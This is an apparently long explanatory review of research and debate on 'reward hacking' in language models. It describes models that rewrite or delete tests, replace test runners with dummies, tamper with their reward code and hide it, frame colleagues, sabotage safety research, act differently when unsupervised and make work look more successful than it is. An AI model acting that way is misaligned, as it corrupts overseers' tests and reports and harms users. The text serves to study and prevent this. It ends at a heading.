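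The models then misbehaved in ways the environments had never rewarded. They pretended to share their developers' goals, sabotaged safety research and cooperated with malicious users. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes it misbehave much more broadly.

Other groups could reproduce the cheating more easily than its spread to other kinds of misconduct. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests and hinted at exploits such as ending the program before any test runs. The model eventually cheated nearly 100 percent of the time. Its misconduct on unrelated tests also rose when the cheating began, but did not rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat.

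Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), of the UK's AI Security Institute, got less consistent results in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, which used two Olmo models and two of OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models. In one test, an AI trading assistant learns that its program will expand if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules, and it can frame a colleague. After learning to cheat from hints, the larger Olmo model framed the colleague in 27 percent of trials and GPT-OSS 20B in 4 percent. The smaller Olmo model reached 65 percent in one run after training on documents about the exploits. Its scores on most other tests stayed in single digits, and GPT-OSS 120B scored hardly any higher than a version trained without loopholes.

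Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS 120B and the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 on a more varied set of exploitable coding tasks, without documents or hints, and both models found exploits on their own. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before doing so, and once it replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. Both models also cheated more on unfamiliar tasks. But they scored close to zero on the tests for broader misconduct that MacDiarmid and colleagues had used, except for one that Kimi had sometimes failed before training.

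Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that the documents may explain part of the difference. A model that has read thousands of pages about "reward hacking" may come to treat many separate tricks as a single trait, perhaps one it associates with a malicious character, while a model that discovers the tricks itself may learn them only as a set of tricks. If so, the term helps create the disposition it describes. The evidence is indirect, because the experiments also differed in many other ways, including the models and the tasks. Jose and Stastny produced the spread with hints alone, so documents aren't necessary for it.

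A later experiment at Anthropic supports the link between rewarded cheating and serious misconduct in a more realistic setting. For *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus in 80 production environments they knew were exploitable. In simulations, the trained model attacked other organizations' systems to steal an answer key, something the starting model never did.

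### Telling the model that the shortcut is allowed

Whether an act is cheating depends on the request. If a user asks for a date function that handles only ten specific examples, code that special-cases them is the right answer. Inoculation prompting uses this fact by adding an instruction during training that requests or permits the unwanted behavior. Developers remove the instruction when they use the model.

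Tan and colleagues demonstrated the principle with a harmless example, training GPT-4.1 on answers that were all in Spanish and capital letters, with the added instruction "You always speak in Spanish." Without the instruction, the trained model answered in English but still often used capitals. Because the instruction already led the model to answer in Spanish, training did less to make Spanish a general habit.

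A toy calculation helps explain the effect. Supervised training pushes harder toward answers to which the model gives a low probability. If a model chooses between two date functions, the push toward the one in the example is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. If the model would special-case only 5 percent of the time under an ordinary prompt, the push is 0.95. If an instruction to special-case raises that to 90 percent, the push falls to 0.10. Tan and colleagues propose a similar account, in which an instruction that makes the behavior less surprising reduces the pressure on the model to change in general.

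In a separate paper, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) applied the method to cheating itself. They trained a small Qwen model on programming solutions that all hard-coded the answer to a visible test. When the training prompts included an instruction to write code that works only on that test, the model learned to cheat less and wrote more correct programs once the instruction was removed. Instructions unrelated to cheating worked much worse, so changing the prompt between training and use does not by itself explain the benefit.

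In reinforcement learning, inoculation can limit the spread from cheating to other misconduct, even when the model still cheats. Jose and Stastny repeated their training with an instruction that the only goal was to pass the tests and that reward hacking counted as aligned behavior. The model still learned to cheat, but its scores for other misconduct were very similar to those of models that had never learned to cheat. MacDiarmid and colleagues had reported the same pattern, and inoculation was the most reliable of the remedies they tried.

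Training rewarded the same cheating with and without the instruction, so a flawed reward alone can't explain why the misconduct spread in only one case. A natural interpretation is that models also learn from how an act relates to the request. Repeatedly taking a shortcut that nobody has allowed fits the character of an assistant that ignores what people want, while taking one that the instruction allows fits a cooperative assistant. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction works by "explaining away" the bad intent that a model would otherwise infer from its training examples.

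Several results cast some doubt on this interpretation. Yudelson and Ivanov tried the reverse: they told their models during training that cheating was unsafe and completely unacceptable, but still rewarded it. If disobedience is what generalizes to broader misconduct, this should have increased that misconduct, but it caused almost none. However, the warning may have had little effect on how the models understood the task, since their reasoning never mentioned it. Golechha and colleagues tried inoculation itself and saw no clear benefit, although they consider those results too noisy to conclude much from.

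Jose and Stastny tested whether a model could be inoculated in advance against the misalignment that can follow from learning to cheat. They trained it on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find faults in their tests. Afterwards the model spoke well of reward hacking, even under hostile questioning, and was more approving of its own cheating. But when it then learned to cheat in reinforcement learning, it became more misaligned than a model that had not been trained on the documents. Its runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on an average of ten measures of misconduct, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other model. This suggests that a model's stated opinion of an act does not reliably predict what it will learn from doing it.

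Inoculation may also hide misconduct instead of preventing it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that inoculated models behaved well on standard tests but could misbehave when a prompt resembled the inoculation, even if the prompt was innocent or meant the opposite. Tan and colleagues had already seen this in a model trained on insecure code, which misbehaved when told "You write secure code." The effect was weaker but persisted when models trained on their own answers or on examples that included reasoning. Both kinds of training are closer to how companies use reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues note that Anthropic has used inoculation in production training.

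The same idea explains what happened to GPT-4o-mini in the experiment with honest answers. Azarbal and colleagues removed an instruction that would have accounted for the suspicious reasoning, so the model learned to reason that way by default. Azarbal later reversed the method, generating answers under instructions that discourage misbehavior and then training on them under instructions that tolerate it.

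### From the cheating back to the reward

METR presumed that o3 cheated on its tasks because similar cheating had earned reward in training. But a model can cheat even if its reward was not flawed. Models cheated more after training on descriptions of cheating, on examples of cheating to imitate, or on honest answers with suspicious reasoning, though none of these methods rewarded cheating.

A flawed reward does not always produce cheating. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built an arithmetic game in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model writes its solution in one file, and a test in another file checks it, but the model can change both files. The researchers rewarded eight models for passing the test. Only two learned to cheat, while the other six became better at the game.

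Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned the resistant models on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, which had cheated in about 1.2 percent of them, fewer than 200. The models still hardly ever cheated after this stage, but several learned to when trained with the same flawed reward. Qwen2.5-7B ended up cheating in 96 percent of its attempts, almost always by rewriting the test, as o4-mini had sometimes done. One of the two models that had learned to cheat without examples changed the target number instead. Llama 3.1 8B resisted even after seeing the examples.

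The flawed reward only partly explains why Qwen2.5-7B cheated, because it amplified a habit that came from another model's answers. The researchers had followed common practice and kept every answer that passed the test, so selecting answers by score had already favored cheating before reinforcement learning began. Hu and colleagues found a related effect in a small additional test with a grader that accepted cheating. All their models learned to cheat more, but those previously trained on text about Claude cheating reasoned about reward much more often.

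None of these experiments can show how often the inference fails for commercial models. To make an effect visible, the researchers used millions of words on one subject, examples selected for cheating, or an instruction to cheat. To estimate a rate, someone would need the training records of many commercial models and would have to identify the models that cheat but were never rewarded for it.

Developers' disclosures suggest that flawed rewards are a common cause of cheating. Anthropic blamed reinforcement learning for the special-casing in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a later assessment of cybersecurity incidents, it wrote that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that "incentivize misaligned behaviors". Azarbal and colleagues consider a flawed reward the likely explanation for cheating in leading models, and write that their own mechanism is "almost certainly not"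 the reason. A flawed reward is therefore a reasonable first guess when a commercial model cheats, but that guess doesn't establish the cause of any particular act.

A developer who misjudges the cause may fix the wrong thing. Better tests would have helped in MacDiarmid and colleagues' environments, where cheating passed, but would have made no difference to the 146 honest solutions, which contained no cheating. For those, the developer would have to examine the reasoning, or the difference between the instructions used to generate the solutions and those used in training.

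## Mid-2025 to early 2026: Objections to the broad use and the replies

Calling special-cased code "reward hacking" may suggest a cause that nobody has checked, since the same code can come from a flawed reward, from documents about cheating or from honest examples. AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes made this objection in *steve2152's Shortform*, his page of notes, in spring 2025, when people were sharing examples of o3 lying and cheating. He agreed that the behavior was bad but didn't see why everyone called it reward hacking.

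### What is the model scoring highly on?

Byrnes defined reward hacking as getting a high reward in reinforcement learning through strategies that the reward's designers did not want. The examples of o3 cheating came from deployment, where there is no such reward. Companies sometimes collect thumbs-up ratings from users, but he doubted that these had anything to do with the cheating.

o3 might have cheated on some of its training questions and received reward for it, which Byrnes would call reward hacking. But OpenAI might also have used training in which cheating never paid, and this might have made o3 ruthless about getting results. With the date function, a developer could generate fresh test dates for every attempt, so that special-casing never passed. Training would then favor agents that keep working until every test passes. Given ten fixed examples by a user, an agent with that habit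 might keep working until it hit on special-casing.

Zach Stein-Perlman replied with Anthropic's statement that special-casing in Claude 3.7 Sonnet had emerged from reward hacking during training. Byrnes then became much more sympathetic to the claim that o3 may cheat because some reward hacking happened in its training. But he still thought that a customer who sees that o3 has edited the unit tests, the small automatic checks that come with a program, would be wrong to say it "reward-hacked", because the customer knows nothing about its training.

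Byrnes's strongest counterexample to the broad use involves a customer named Harry, who writes, "Please debug this code. Don't cheat." o3 then deletes the unit tests. Byrnes asks what objective the model is scoring highly on. It can't be Harry's opinion of the work, because he didn't want cheating, or the literal request, because deleting tests is not debugging and he had ruled out cheating. Harry's case has no equivalent to the points that the boat in the lagoon collected or the high scores that evolutionary algorithms gave their odd designs.

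Rauno Arike thought much of the confusion came from treating "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" as synonyms. Arike would keep "reward hacking" for reinforcement learning and use "specification gaming" whenever a model satisfies the literal wording of an objective but not its purpose, including when the objective is stated in a prompt. If Harry had asked o3 to rewrite the code and get all the tests to pass, deleting them might count as specification gaming. But Harry had simply asked o3 to debug the code, so Arike agreed with Byrnes that deleting the tests was not specification gaming, and called it a failure to follow instructions.

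Byrnes also suggested replacements for the term, including "lying and cheating" and "loophole-finding". A longer one described the model as generalizing from training that had rewarded cheating. He pointed out that this phrase implies that the model would not be cheating now if it had had no chances to cheat successfully in training. He thought this hypothesis might or might not be true, and that people should state it openly rather than imply it by their choice of words. Later experiments support his caution. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner removed every cheating solution they could find from their training examples, and GPT-4o-mini still cheated more after training.

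Byrnes is less convincing on sycophancy. He wrote that sycophancy, even if it came from reinforcement learning on user feedback, is not reward hacking unless the average user dislikes it, and he guessed that the average user likes a good deal of it. But his own definition refers to what the person who set up the reward wanted, not to what users enjoy. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o, so it evidently did not want that much flattery. If training on user ratings reinforced it, the flattery fits his definition regardless of whether users liked it.

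Another participant, cubefox, described how training can encourage false claims even when the grader never accepts a wrong answer. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. A model with a 5 percent chance of being right averages 0.05 by guessing and 0 by admitting ignorance, so training favors guessing. This complicates the idea of cheating-proof training, because accurate grading can still reward bluffing.

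### Whether anyone trained on the score

A commenter named Kei defended a broader use, writing that people commonly apply both terms to unwanted behavior that scores highly on an evaluation, especially if a similar evaluation could plausibly appear in training. OpenAI, for example, had used "reward hacking" for an unintended solution that o1-preview found to a cybersecurity exercise. Kei thought it useful to have a name for such behavior that did not depend on reinforcement learning, and objected that Byrnes's phrase "ruthless consequentialism" implied an intention the model might not have.

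Byrnes and Kei could both appeal to DeepMind's 2020 definition of specification gaming, which requires only that a behavior satisfy the literal objective without achieving its purpose. Byrnes noted that DeepMind's AI examples all involved a process that scored the result highly. Kei replied that the public list of cases also included behavior during evaluations. In one such case, METR asked o1-preview to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. After several failures, o1-preview copied the reference model and added random noise to the copy's weights to make it look fine-tuned.

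In Kei's main argument, a thought experiment, Kei builds a training environment for a friend, with a goal in mind and a score meant to measure it. The friend puts a model in the environment, and it scores highly by doing something Kei didn't want. Kei argued that it would be strange if we had to know whether the friend used the score to update the model before we could call this specification gaming. Kei would use the term even if nobody had ever meant to train on the score.

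This is a good argument for a term that describes how an act relates to a score. If an agent special-cases ten dates and passes ten tests, we can tell from the code, the tests and their purpose alone that it has gamed them. But if we learned that the friend did train on the score, we would also have a reason to expect the agent to do the same again. Byrnes was asking what causes the behavior, and the thought experiment doesn't identify a cause.

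It also assumes that somebody computes a score. Kei was more hesitant about ordinary prompts, where it is unclear what the proxy would be. Kei admitted to sometimes using the term for behavior that would have scored highly if there had been an evaluation, and called this "a bit sloppy".

However, the result depends on which evaluation we imagine. Suppose the agent's date function passes seven tests and fails three, and the agent deletes the three that fail. An evaluator who counts failures will see an improvement from three to none. One who counts passes will see seven before and after, and one who restores the original tests will also find no improvement.

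Kei suggested that the best stand-in for a score in such cases might be whether the user believes the model did what they wanted. A model that regularly fooled users could then count as gaming that belief, although Kei considered this borderline. A model that edits tests without fooling anyone would not count, which excludes Harry's case if he notices what o3 did. By the end of the exchange, Kei was inclined to use "reward hacking" mainly for training and "specification gaming" for both training and evaluations, which is close to Arike's proposal.

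### Does reward hacking show that models want reward?

Alex Turner had a different complaint, which arose from Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. The essay had argued that reinforcement learning would not, by default, produce agents that mainly care about reward. When 2025 models turned out to "reward hack" so often, people asked whether this proved the essay wrong. Turner answered that they were using "reward" in two senses.

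An agent that optimizes reward tries to increase it as an end in itself. It might rewrite its reward function to return the maximum value, or search for the input its reward model rates highest. An agent that games a specification finds an unintended way of doing the task, such as special-casing, that happens to earn more reward. Turner considered the observed cases almost purely specification gaming, which was not the subject of the 2022 essay.

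The word had misled Turner too. Turner had started drafting a post conceding that some of the essay's predictions were wrong before remembering what the essay had predicted. Turner argued that if people had said that models game specifications a lot, hardly anyone would have taken this as evidence that models want reward.

A model that writes about getting a higher reward may not be seeking reward for its own sake. Turner suggests that it may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating what it has read about AI systems, or seeking reward only as a means to something else. This is consistent with Hu and colleagues' experiment, in which models reasoned about reward after only reading documents.

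Turner did revise one argument from 2022, which expected agents to form their goals before they knew anything about reward, as people come to value their friends before they learn about the brain's reward system. But language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning starts, so reinforcement learning could strengthen thoughts about reward from the beginning. Turner now considers reward optimization more likely, but still predicts that it will not arise spontaneously from standard training.

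Turner specified what a published result would have to show to refute the prediction. The model would have to choose reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward in more than 70 percent of cases, across varied tasks. The tendency would have to come from standard reinforcement learning, not from instructions or demonstrations. The model would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself, for example by tampering with it or deceiving the process that assigns it. This last condition makes the prediction narrower than the idea it is meant to test. Turner accepts that an agent can optimize reward without tampering, by choosing whatever action it expects to score highest. If such an agent only exploited loopholes in its tasks, it might not refute the prediction, even though it optimized only for reward.

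One reader of Turner's argument agreed that o3 would probably not seize control of its reward if it could, but thought that o3 does, in some sense, want to "solve the task". Such models sometimes try strange methods that training never explicitly rewarded, as long as the methods fit their idea of a solution. That idea can include tampering with the test code, so it may be closer to the reward than to what the user had in mind. The reader thought this tendency could make reinforcement learning unsafe, for much the same reasons as a pure desire for reward would, if it kept growing with each new generation of models.

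According to this reply, Turner's distinction is valid but not very reassuring. A user whose tests have disappeared gains little from learning that the agent wanted to solve the task rather than to get reward. Another reader asked what practical difference the distinction made, since a deployed model usually has no reward to seize. The answer was that developers confident that a model wanted the reward itself would work harder to protect the reward function and worry less about whether the model had learned some other goal. Future models may also keep learning while people use them. They would then receive rewards in deployment, and Byrnes's point that deployed models receive none would no longer hold.

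The observed cases also may not all fall on the same side of Turner's line. One commenter brought up a model that had to make a program run quickly and overwrote the timer so that it returned zero, which looked to the commenter more like hacking the reward than gaming a task. Another saw the timer as an input to the reward function, like a robot's camera, and therefore as part of what the agent was gaming. Everitt and colleagues had counted corrupting inputs as reward tampering. The classification therefore depends on where someone draws the boundary of the reward process, and it wouldn't establish the model's goal.

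A harsher critic said that Turner's 2022 argument covered only a narrow class of algorithms. A note added to the essay in September 2023 limits it to "model-free policy gradient" methods, which strengthen whatever actions led to reward without building an explicit model of the consequences. According to the critic, language models are different because they learned from the writing of people who plan ahead, so a capable one will optimize reward. Turner accepts part of this when he admits that models already know about reward. But a model can understand what a grader rewards without caring about it.

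The argument was still going on in August 2026. The essay *models may behave differently in graded episodes* contrasts "reward-instilled reflexes", habits that were rewarded in training, with "flexible reward-pursuit", in which a model adapts its behavior to whatever will score well. Its author complained that Claude Opus models tend to make work look more successful than it is, and that it is easy to get Opus to understand that a user dislikes this but nearly impossible to get it to stop, which would be odd if it were pursuing the user's approval. A researcher objected that experiments had shown models adapting to what they believe a grader wants. The author accepted those results and held that the behavior depends on context, so both descriptions may be true of the same model.

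### Two phenomena with one name

In *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, which appeared by March 2026, Azarbal argues that people use the term for two phenomena, "misspecified-reward exploitation" and "task gaming". Azarbal credits Turner with pointing out that "reward hacking" and training on a flawed reward may not be the same thing.

In misspecified-reward exploitation, a model earns a high training reward through a strategy the developers would have preferred not to reward. Identifying it requires knowing the model, the reward function that trained it and, as far as it can be defined, the true reward, not just observing the model's behavior.

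Task gaming means cheating on a task set in the prompt, and it can be visible in a single transcript. In one of Azarbal's examples, the cheat relies on Python letting a program define when two objects count as equal. A model can return an object that counts as equal to anything, so it passes every test that compares it with the right answer. In an example from *School of Reward Hacks*, a user asks for a haiku about nature and says it will be scored on syllables and the number of nature words. The answer begins with the word "tree" five times.

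The two often occur together, but each can occur alone:

| | A flawed training reward reinforced it | No flawed training reward reinforced it |
|---|---|---|
| The model cheats on a stated task | Special-casing learned in coding environments that accept it | Special-casing learned from documents about cheating or from honest solutions |
| The model does not cheat on a stated task | Flattery, or overuse of a word such as "genuinely", learned from a reward model that favors it | Neither term applies |

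Azarbal anticipates that someone might try to fill the upper right cell by appealing to hidden rewards, since any training process can be described as if it had a reward. Supervised fine-tuning, for instance, can be described as rewarding a model for matching its examples. Every bad habit would then count as misspecified-reward exploitation. Azarbal rejects this usage as unnatural and too broad to be useful.

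#### Causes and remedies

Azarbal mainly worries that using one term for both will lead readers to take a case of task gaming as proof that a flawed reward produced it. For example, Palisade's chess study introduces specification gaming mostly with cases from training, then shows finished models cheating at chess without analyzing how they were trained. Azarbal doesn't accuse Palisade of a mistake, and Arike pointed out that the study claims to demonstrate specification gaming, not reward hacking. But a hurried reader could still conclude that a flawed reward caused the cheating. Azarbal also thought METR's explanation for the cheating it observed was plausible but not fully substantiated.

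If a model learned to cheat from well-designed training tasks that rewarded persistence, its developer would have no faulty test to fix. In that case, Azarbal suggests making the model less determined to appear successful and more willing to admit defeat. In *ImpossibleBench*, GPT-5 cheated much less when it could ask for human help. This makes the suggestion plausible, although the option to ask for help didn't change the model itself.

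However, developers can sometimes prevent models from exploiting a misspecified reward without repairing the reward. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* tested Azarbal's reversed form of inoculation, which takes answers written under strict instructions and pairs them with permissive instructions during training. This kept the models from learning to special-case code, overwrite evaluation functions or flatter users, even though the training signals still mistakenly reinforced such behavior. Azarbal acknowledged that the method can hurt learning. In one comparison raised by a reader, it lowered both the training reward and the true reward.

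#### Dangers

Azarbal considers task gaming on its own "more of a nuisance than an immediate threat", except in AI safety research. Companies increasingly use AI systems for research, and subtle cheating may be easier in research on making AI safe than in research on making it more capable. The easiest way to raise a coding benchmark score without an obvious cheat may be to improve the model. In safety research, however, an AI system might try a new training method and find that the trained model behaves better in safety tests but also notices more often that it is being tested. The system could report the better behavior and leave out the likely reason for it. A model that cheats this subtly might do useful work on capabilities while failing to make its successors safe.

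Azarbal adds that cheating reinforced by a flawed reward carries a risk of emergent misalignment. Developers would probably notice open and persistent cheating and might discard the model. But a model that became misaligned partway through training, and understood its situation, might stop cheating to avoid attention while keeping its new goals.

Misspecified-reward exploitation that doesn't involve task gaming varies most in severity. Overusing the word "genuinely" is harmless, but learning to deceive people or seek power would be far more worrying than cheating on a test.

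Because one category covers such a range, the distinction is a poor guide to how serious a case is. Task gaming can also be serious when an agent has access to real systems. The model that Qi, Wright and colleagues trained cheated on a task by attacking other organizations, in simulations, to steal an answer key. The severity came from what the model would do and what it could reach. Knowing the cause is more useful for predicting whether other models will do the same, and for choosing how to prevent it, than for judging severity.

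Some concerns about cheating apply whatever its cause, and these are the best argument for a broad term. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, a post from 2025, warns that models may hide their cheating because they expect a penalty if caught, and that some researchers at AI companies may settle for quick fixes without good long-term safety properties. People have to detect hidden cheating before they can establish its cause, so a word that covers all of it is convenient, though "cheating" would also cover it without suggesting a reward.

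### If the model does want the reward

Azarbal concedes that the two phenomena are nearly the same in a reward-seeking model. Such a model could work out how training assigns reward and treat a high score as its real task. If it flattered users because flattery was an easy way to score, it would be cheating on a task it had inferred for itself, and training would reinforce the cheating. A commenter on *Confusion around the term reward hacking* went further, arguing that if the prompt doesn't have to state the task, any "fully situationally aware" model that exploits a flawed reward is also task gaming. The commenter meant a model that completely understands its own situation, including how its training works.

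The date function example shows that the merger is limited. Suppose a reward-seeking agent trains only on fresh dates, so it can score highly only by writing a general function, and it does so throughout training. An evaluator then gives it ten fixed dates, and it special-cases them because it expects this to score highest. The agent is now task gaming, although no flawed reward reinforced cheating. Better tests in training would not have prevented this, because the training tests were already sound.

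An agent can also exploit a misspecified reward without trying to cheat, even if it wants reward. If a reward model slightly favors the word "genuinely", for example, the agent may come to use it more often during training without noticing. The commenter excludes such cases by assuming that the agent knows everything about its training, which no real model does. The two phenomena therefore coincide only when a reward-seeking model is trained on a flawed reward and understands the flaw.

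A model may not be able to detect whether it is in training. OpenAI published reasoning in which a model speculated about how its answer would be scored and referred to both "the evaluation" and "the training environment". The difference may not matter to a model that only tries to satisfy whatever is grading it, but it matters to the developer, who can change the reward in training but can only reinterpret the result of a test.

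Wanting reward is also only one of several motives that could produce high scores. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a broader family of models that pursue whatever makes training preserve their behavior. One model might want the highest reward on its current task, while another might want to be deployed and would give up reward for that. The second model could avoid an exploit if it thought cheating would keep it from being deployed. Whether it cheated would then depend on what it expected developers to tolerate, so a flawed reward would not reliably lead it to cheat.

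Azarbal knew of no reward-seeking models at the time, and argued that people should not choose their vocabulary as if such models existed. Redwood Research already saw signs of similar motives in some models. Even if those models do have such motives, the case for separate terms still holds, because people need a term that doesn't imply the motive when they ask whether a model has it.

### The proposed replacements

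Azarbal recommends keeping "reward hacking" for exploiting misspecified rewards, because this matches most definitions in the research literature, and calling the other phenomenon "task gaming." Redwood Research also separates behavior from motive, but it applies "reward-hacking" to behavior such as writing hard-coded answers to faulty tests. It distinguishes this from seeking reward, so a model can reward-hack in Redwood's sense without wanting reward. Redwood suspects that seeking reward is more dangerous because it involves more ambition.

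NIST mostly uses "reward hacking" for unintended solutions that earn a high reward in training, and "cheating" for loopholes that models use in evaluations. It divides cheating into two categories. In "solution contamination", a model gets information that improperly reveals the answer. In "grader gaming", a model exploits a gap in the scoring system to score highly without doing the intended task.

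These categories cover a case that definitions based on a bad proxy handle poorly. Suppose the agent finds a complete date converter online and submits it. The function passes all ten tests and works on every other date, so the user has no reason to complain. But an evaluator who wanted to know whether the agent could write such a function learns very little. NIST mentions that models' performance fell by about 15 percent when the company Scale AI blocked their access to a website hosting many benchmarks.

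A taxonomy from June 2026 proposes "eval hacking" as an umbrella term for anything that makes evaluation results misleading. It sorts cases by whether they arise during or after training, and by whether they are "strategic" or "accidental". It classifies reward hacking and specification gaming as accidental problems during training, reward tampering as a strategic problem during training, and task gaming as strategic behavior after training. Behavior counts as strategic only if the model knows it is being evaluated.

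The taxonomy gives familiar words new meanings. DeepMind's definition of specification gaming includes a student who copies homework, which is neither accidental nor part of training an AI system. The taxonomy also uses "strategic" for developers who deliberately train a model on a benchmark's questions, so the word can describe either the developer or the model.

The proposals give different names to the same acts:

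| Proposal | Special-casing that training rewards | Special-casing on an outsider's test | Deleting Harry's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arike | Reward hacking | Specification gaming | Failure to follow instructions |
| Azarbal | Misspecified-reward exploitation and task gaming | Task gaming | Task gaming |
| NIST | Reward hacking | Cheating, by grader gaming | A separate issue from evaluation cheating |
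| "Eval hacking" | Reward hacking if accidental | Task gaming if strategic | No term, unless someone scores the result |

A reader needs the fewest facts about the model to apply Arike's "specification gaming" and Azarbal's "task gaming", since the request can be compared with the result. Arike's "reward hacking" and Azarbal's "misspecified-reward exploitation" both require knowledge of the training. The "eval hacking" scheme is the hardest to apply because a reader must judge what the model knew and intended. If two agents submitted identical special-cased code to the same evaluator but only one knew it was being tested, they would fall into different categories under this scheme.

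## 2024 to 2026: Tests of whether models pursue the reward itself

An agent may special-case its date function out of a habit that earned reward in training or as part of a plan to satisfy a grader. Good behavior can be just as ambiguous. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall a game-playing agent that earned reward for collecting a coin, which always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right, but as long as the coin stayed there, nobody could have distinguished this behavior from looking for the coin.

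To tell a habit from a plan to get reward, researchers have to change what earns reward, or what the model believes earns it, and see whether the behavior changes. The habits Turner had in mind in 2022 depend on context. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) quotes Turner's example of an AI that grabs trash whenever its trash detector responds to something near the center of its view. This AI would keep grabbing trash after the reward ended, until further training weakened the habit. An AI that collected trash only to get reward would stop once it learned of the change.

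### A chance to edit the reward

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), by Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic, describes an early experiment in which a language model could change its own reward. The researchers trained the model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways. At first it earned reward by agreeing with users' political views. In a later task it could edit a checklist to make unfinished work look complete. The researchers then gave it a task it had not been trained on, with access to the code that computed its reward. Any tampering there had to carry over from the earlier tasks.

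After the full sequence, the model rewrote its reward function in 45 of 32,768 trials, about one in 730. In seven of those it also altered the tests that would have exposed the change. A model that had not gone through the sequence never tampered in 100,000 trials. Retraining the model not to game the early tasks made tampering rarer but did not eliminate it.

The comparison is good evidence that the training caused the tampering, but weaker evidence that the model was pursuing reward itself. The model had already learned to edit a file that recorded its success, and a reward function is another such file. It met the requirement in Turner's test that a reward optimizer try to influence the reward signal. But it did so rarely, and only after training that Denison and colleagues had designed to lead up to this behavior.

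### Reward that shapes behavior without being its aim

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) adapted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments from 2017, into text games for language models. In some of these environments, the reward the agent observes differs from a hidden reward that measures what the designer wanted. The prompts showed the grid and listed the available moves but did not explain the goal or what earned reward.

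One environment is a boat race in which an agent earns points for crossing arrows in the direction of the course. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini repeatedly stepped onto an arrow and back off, even after writing in its reasoning that it was going back and forth. Çağatan and Zhao count this as reward hacking, but GPT-5-mini averaged 9.4 points of observed reward, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which completed laps, averaged 24.1. Unlike the boat's circling in the lagoon, this unwanted act scored lower than the wanted one, so it fails the third of the four conditions. A model trying to maximize its points would have done better to race.

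Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller Qwen models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, to increase the observed reward. The models settled into the same back-and-forth movement. At the two largest sizes, it earned almost none of the hidden reward and about 22 points of observed reward, which was no more than the untrained Qwen3 model earned from its laps. The trained models had never tried a full lap, so training could not reinforce one. Prompts that encouraged exploration did not prevent similar failures in another environment.

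A second environment shows even more clearly that a model's reason for an action can differ from the reason training reinforced it. The agent has to cross an island to a goal without walking into the water, and it loses a point with every step. The smaller models walked into the water, apparently because they mistook it for the goal. Training reinforced this mistake because entering the water ended the episode, which lost fewer points than wandering around.

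These results support Turner's view that reward strengthens whatever a model happens to do and need not become its goal. The results from a third environment fit this view less well. There, an agent that takes a shortcut loses observed points only when a supervisor is present. The four larger models that Çağatan and Zhao tested without training took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there. After training, the 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 points of observed reward, roughly the maximum, but only about 25 of the hidden reward, which always deducts points for the shortcut. A model that still took the shortcut in front of the supervisor would be unlikely to score so well on observed reward, so this one had probably learned to take it only when unsupervised. A model seeking reward would do the same, but a model could also learn this behavior as two simple habits, one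 for each situation.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, developed a more direct test. They define reward-seeking as how much a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about what a grader rewards, and they measure it by changing those beliefs.

Simply telling the model in a prompt what the grader wants can fail because the model may not believe it, or may recognize a test and do whatever it thinks the testers hope to see. One model wrote that it should side with users because graders would reward that, so a choice that looked like loyalty to users was an attempt to please the grader.

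The researchers instead fine-tuned the model on invented documents, such as news articles, style guides and academic papers. The documents described what a grader rewards but didn't show any AI system acting on it, because the model might otherwise have imitated the example. Each set of facts took about 4,600 documents, or 10 million tokens.

At first, the researchers taught the model only one party's preference at a time, which gave misleading results. For example, one test model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European Union law required a certain coding style, inferred that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. A model that learns what its grader likes may similarly infer that users like the same thing.

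They therefore set two parties against each other. In Python, a programmer can build a list with a loop or with a compact expression called a list comprehension. One copy of a model learned that the grader rewards comprehensions while users prefer loops, and a second copy learned the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = (rate of comprehensions in the first copy) − (rate of comprehensions in the second copy).

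If the first copy writes comprehensions 90 percent of the time and the second 20 percent, the gap is 70 points in the grader's favor. A model that followed users would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both parties would have a gap of zero. The researchers compared odds instead of percentages for their main results, because a rate already near 0 or 100 percent can't go much further.

They checked the method on three models, each trained to please a different party: users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it identified the right party every time. But on three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favored the grader. The researchers attribute this to incomplete training, partly because the original model already leaned toward the grader. This is plausible, but it means that a positive gap doesn't by itself show that a model learned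 to seek reward through its own reinforcement learning. Changes in the gap during training are more informative.

#### What changed in o3

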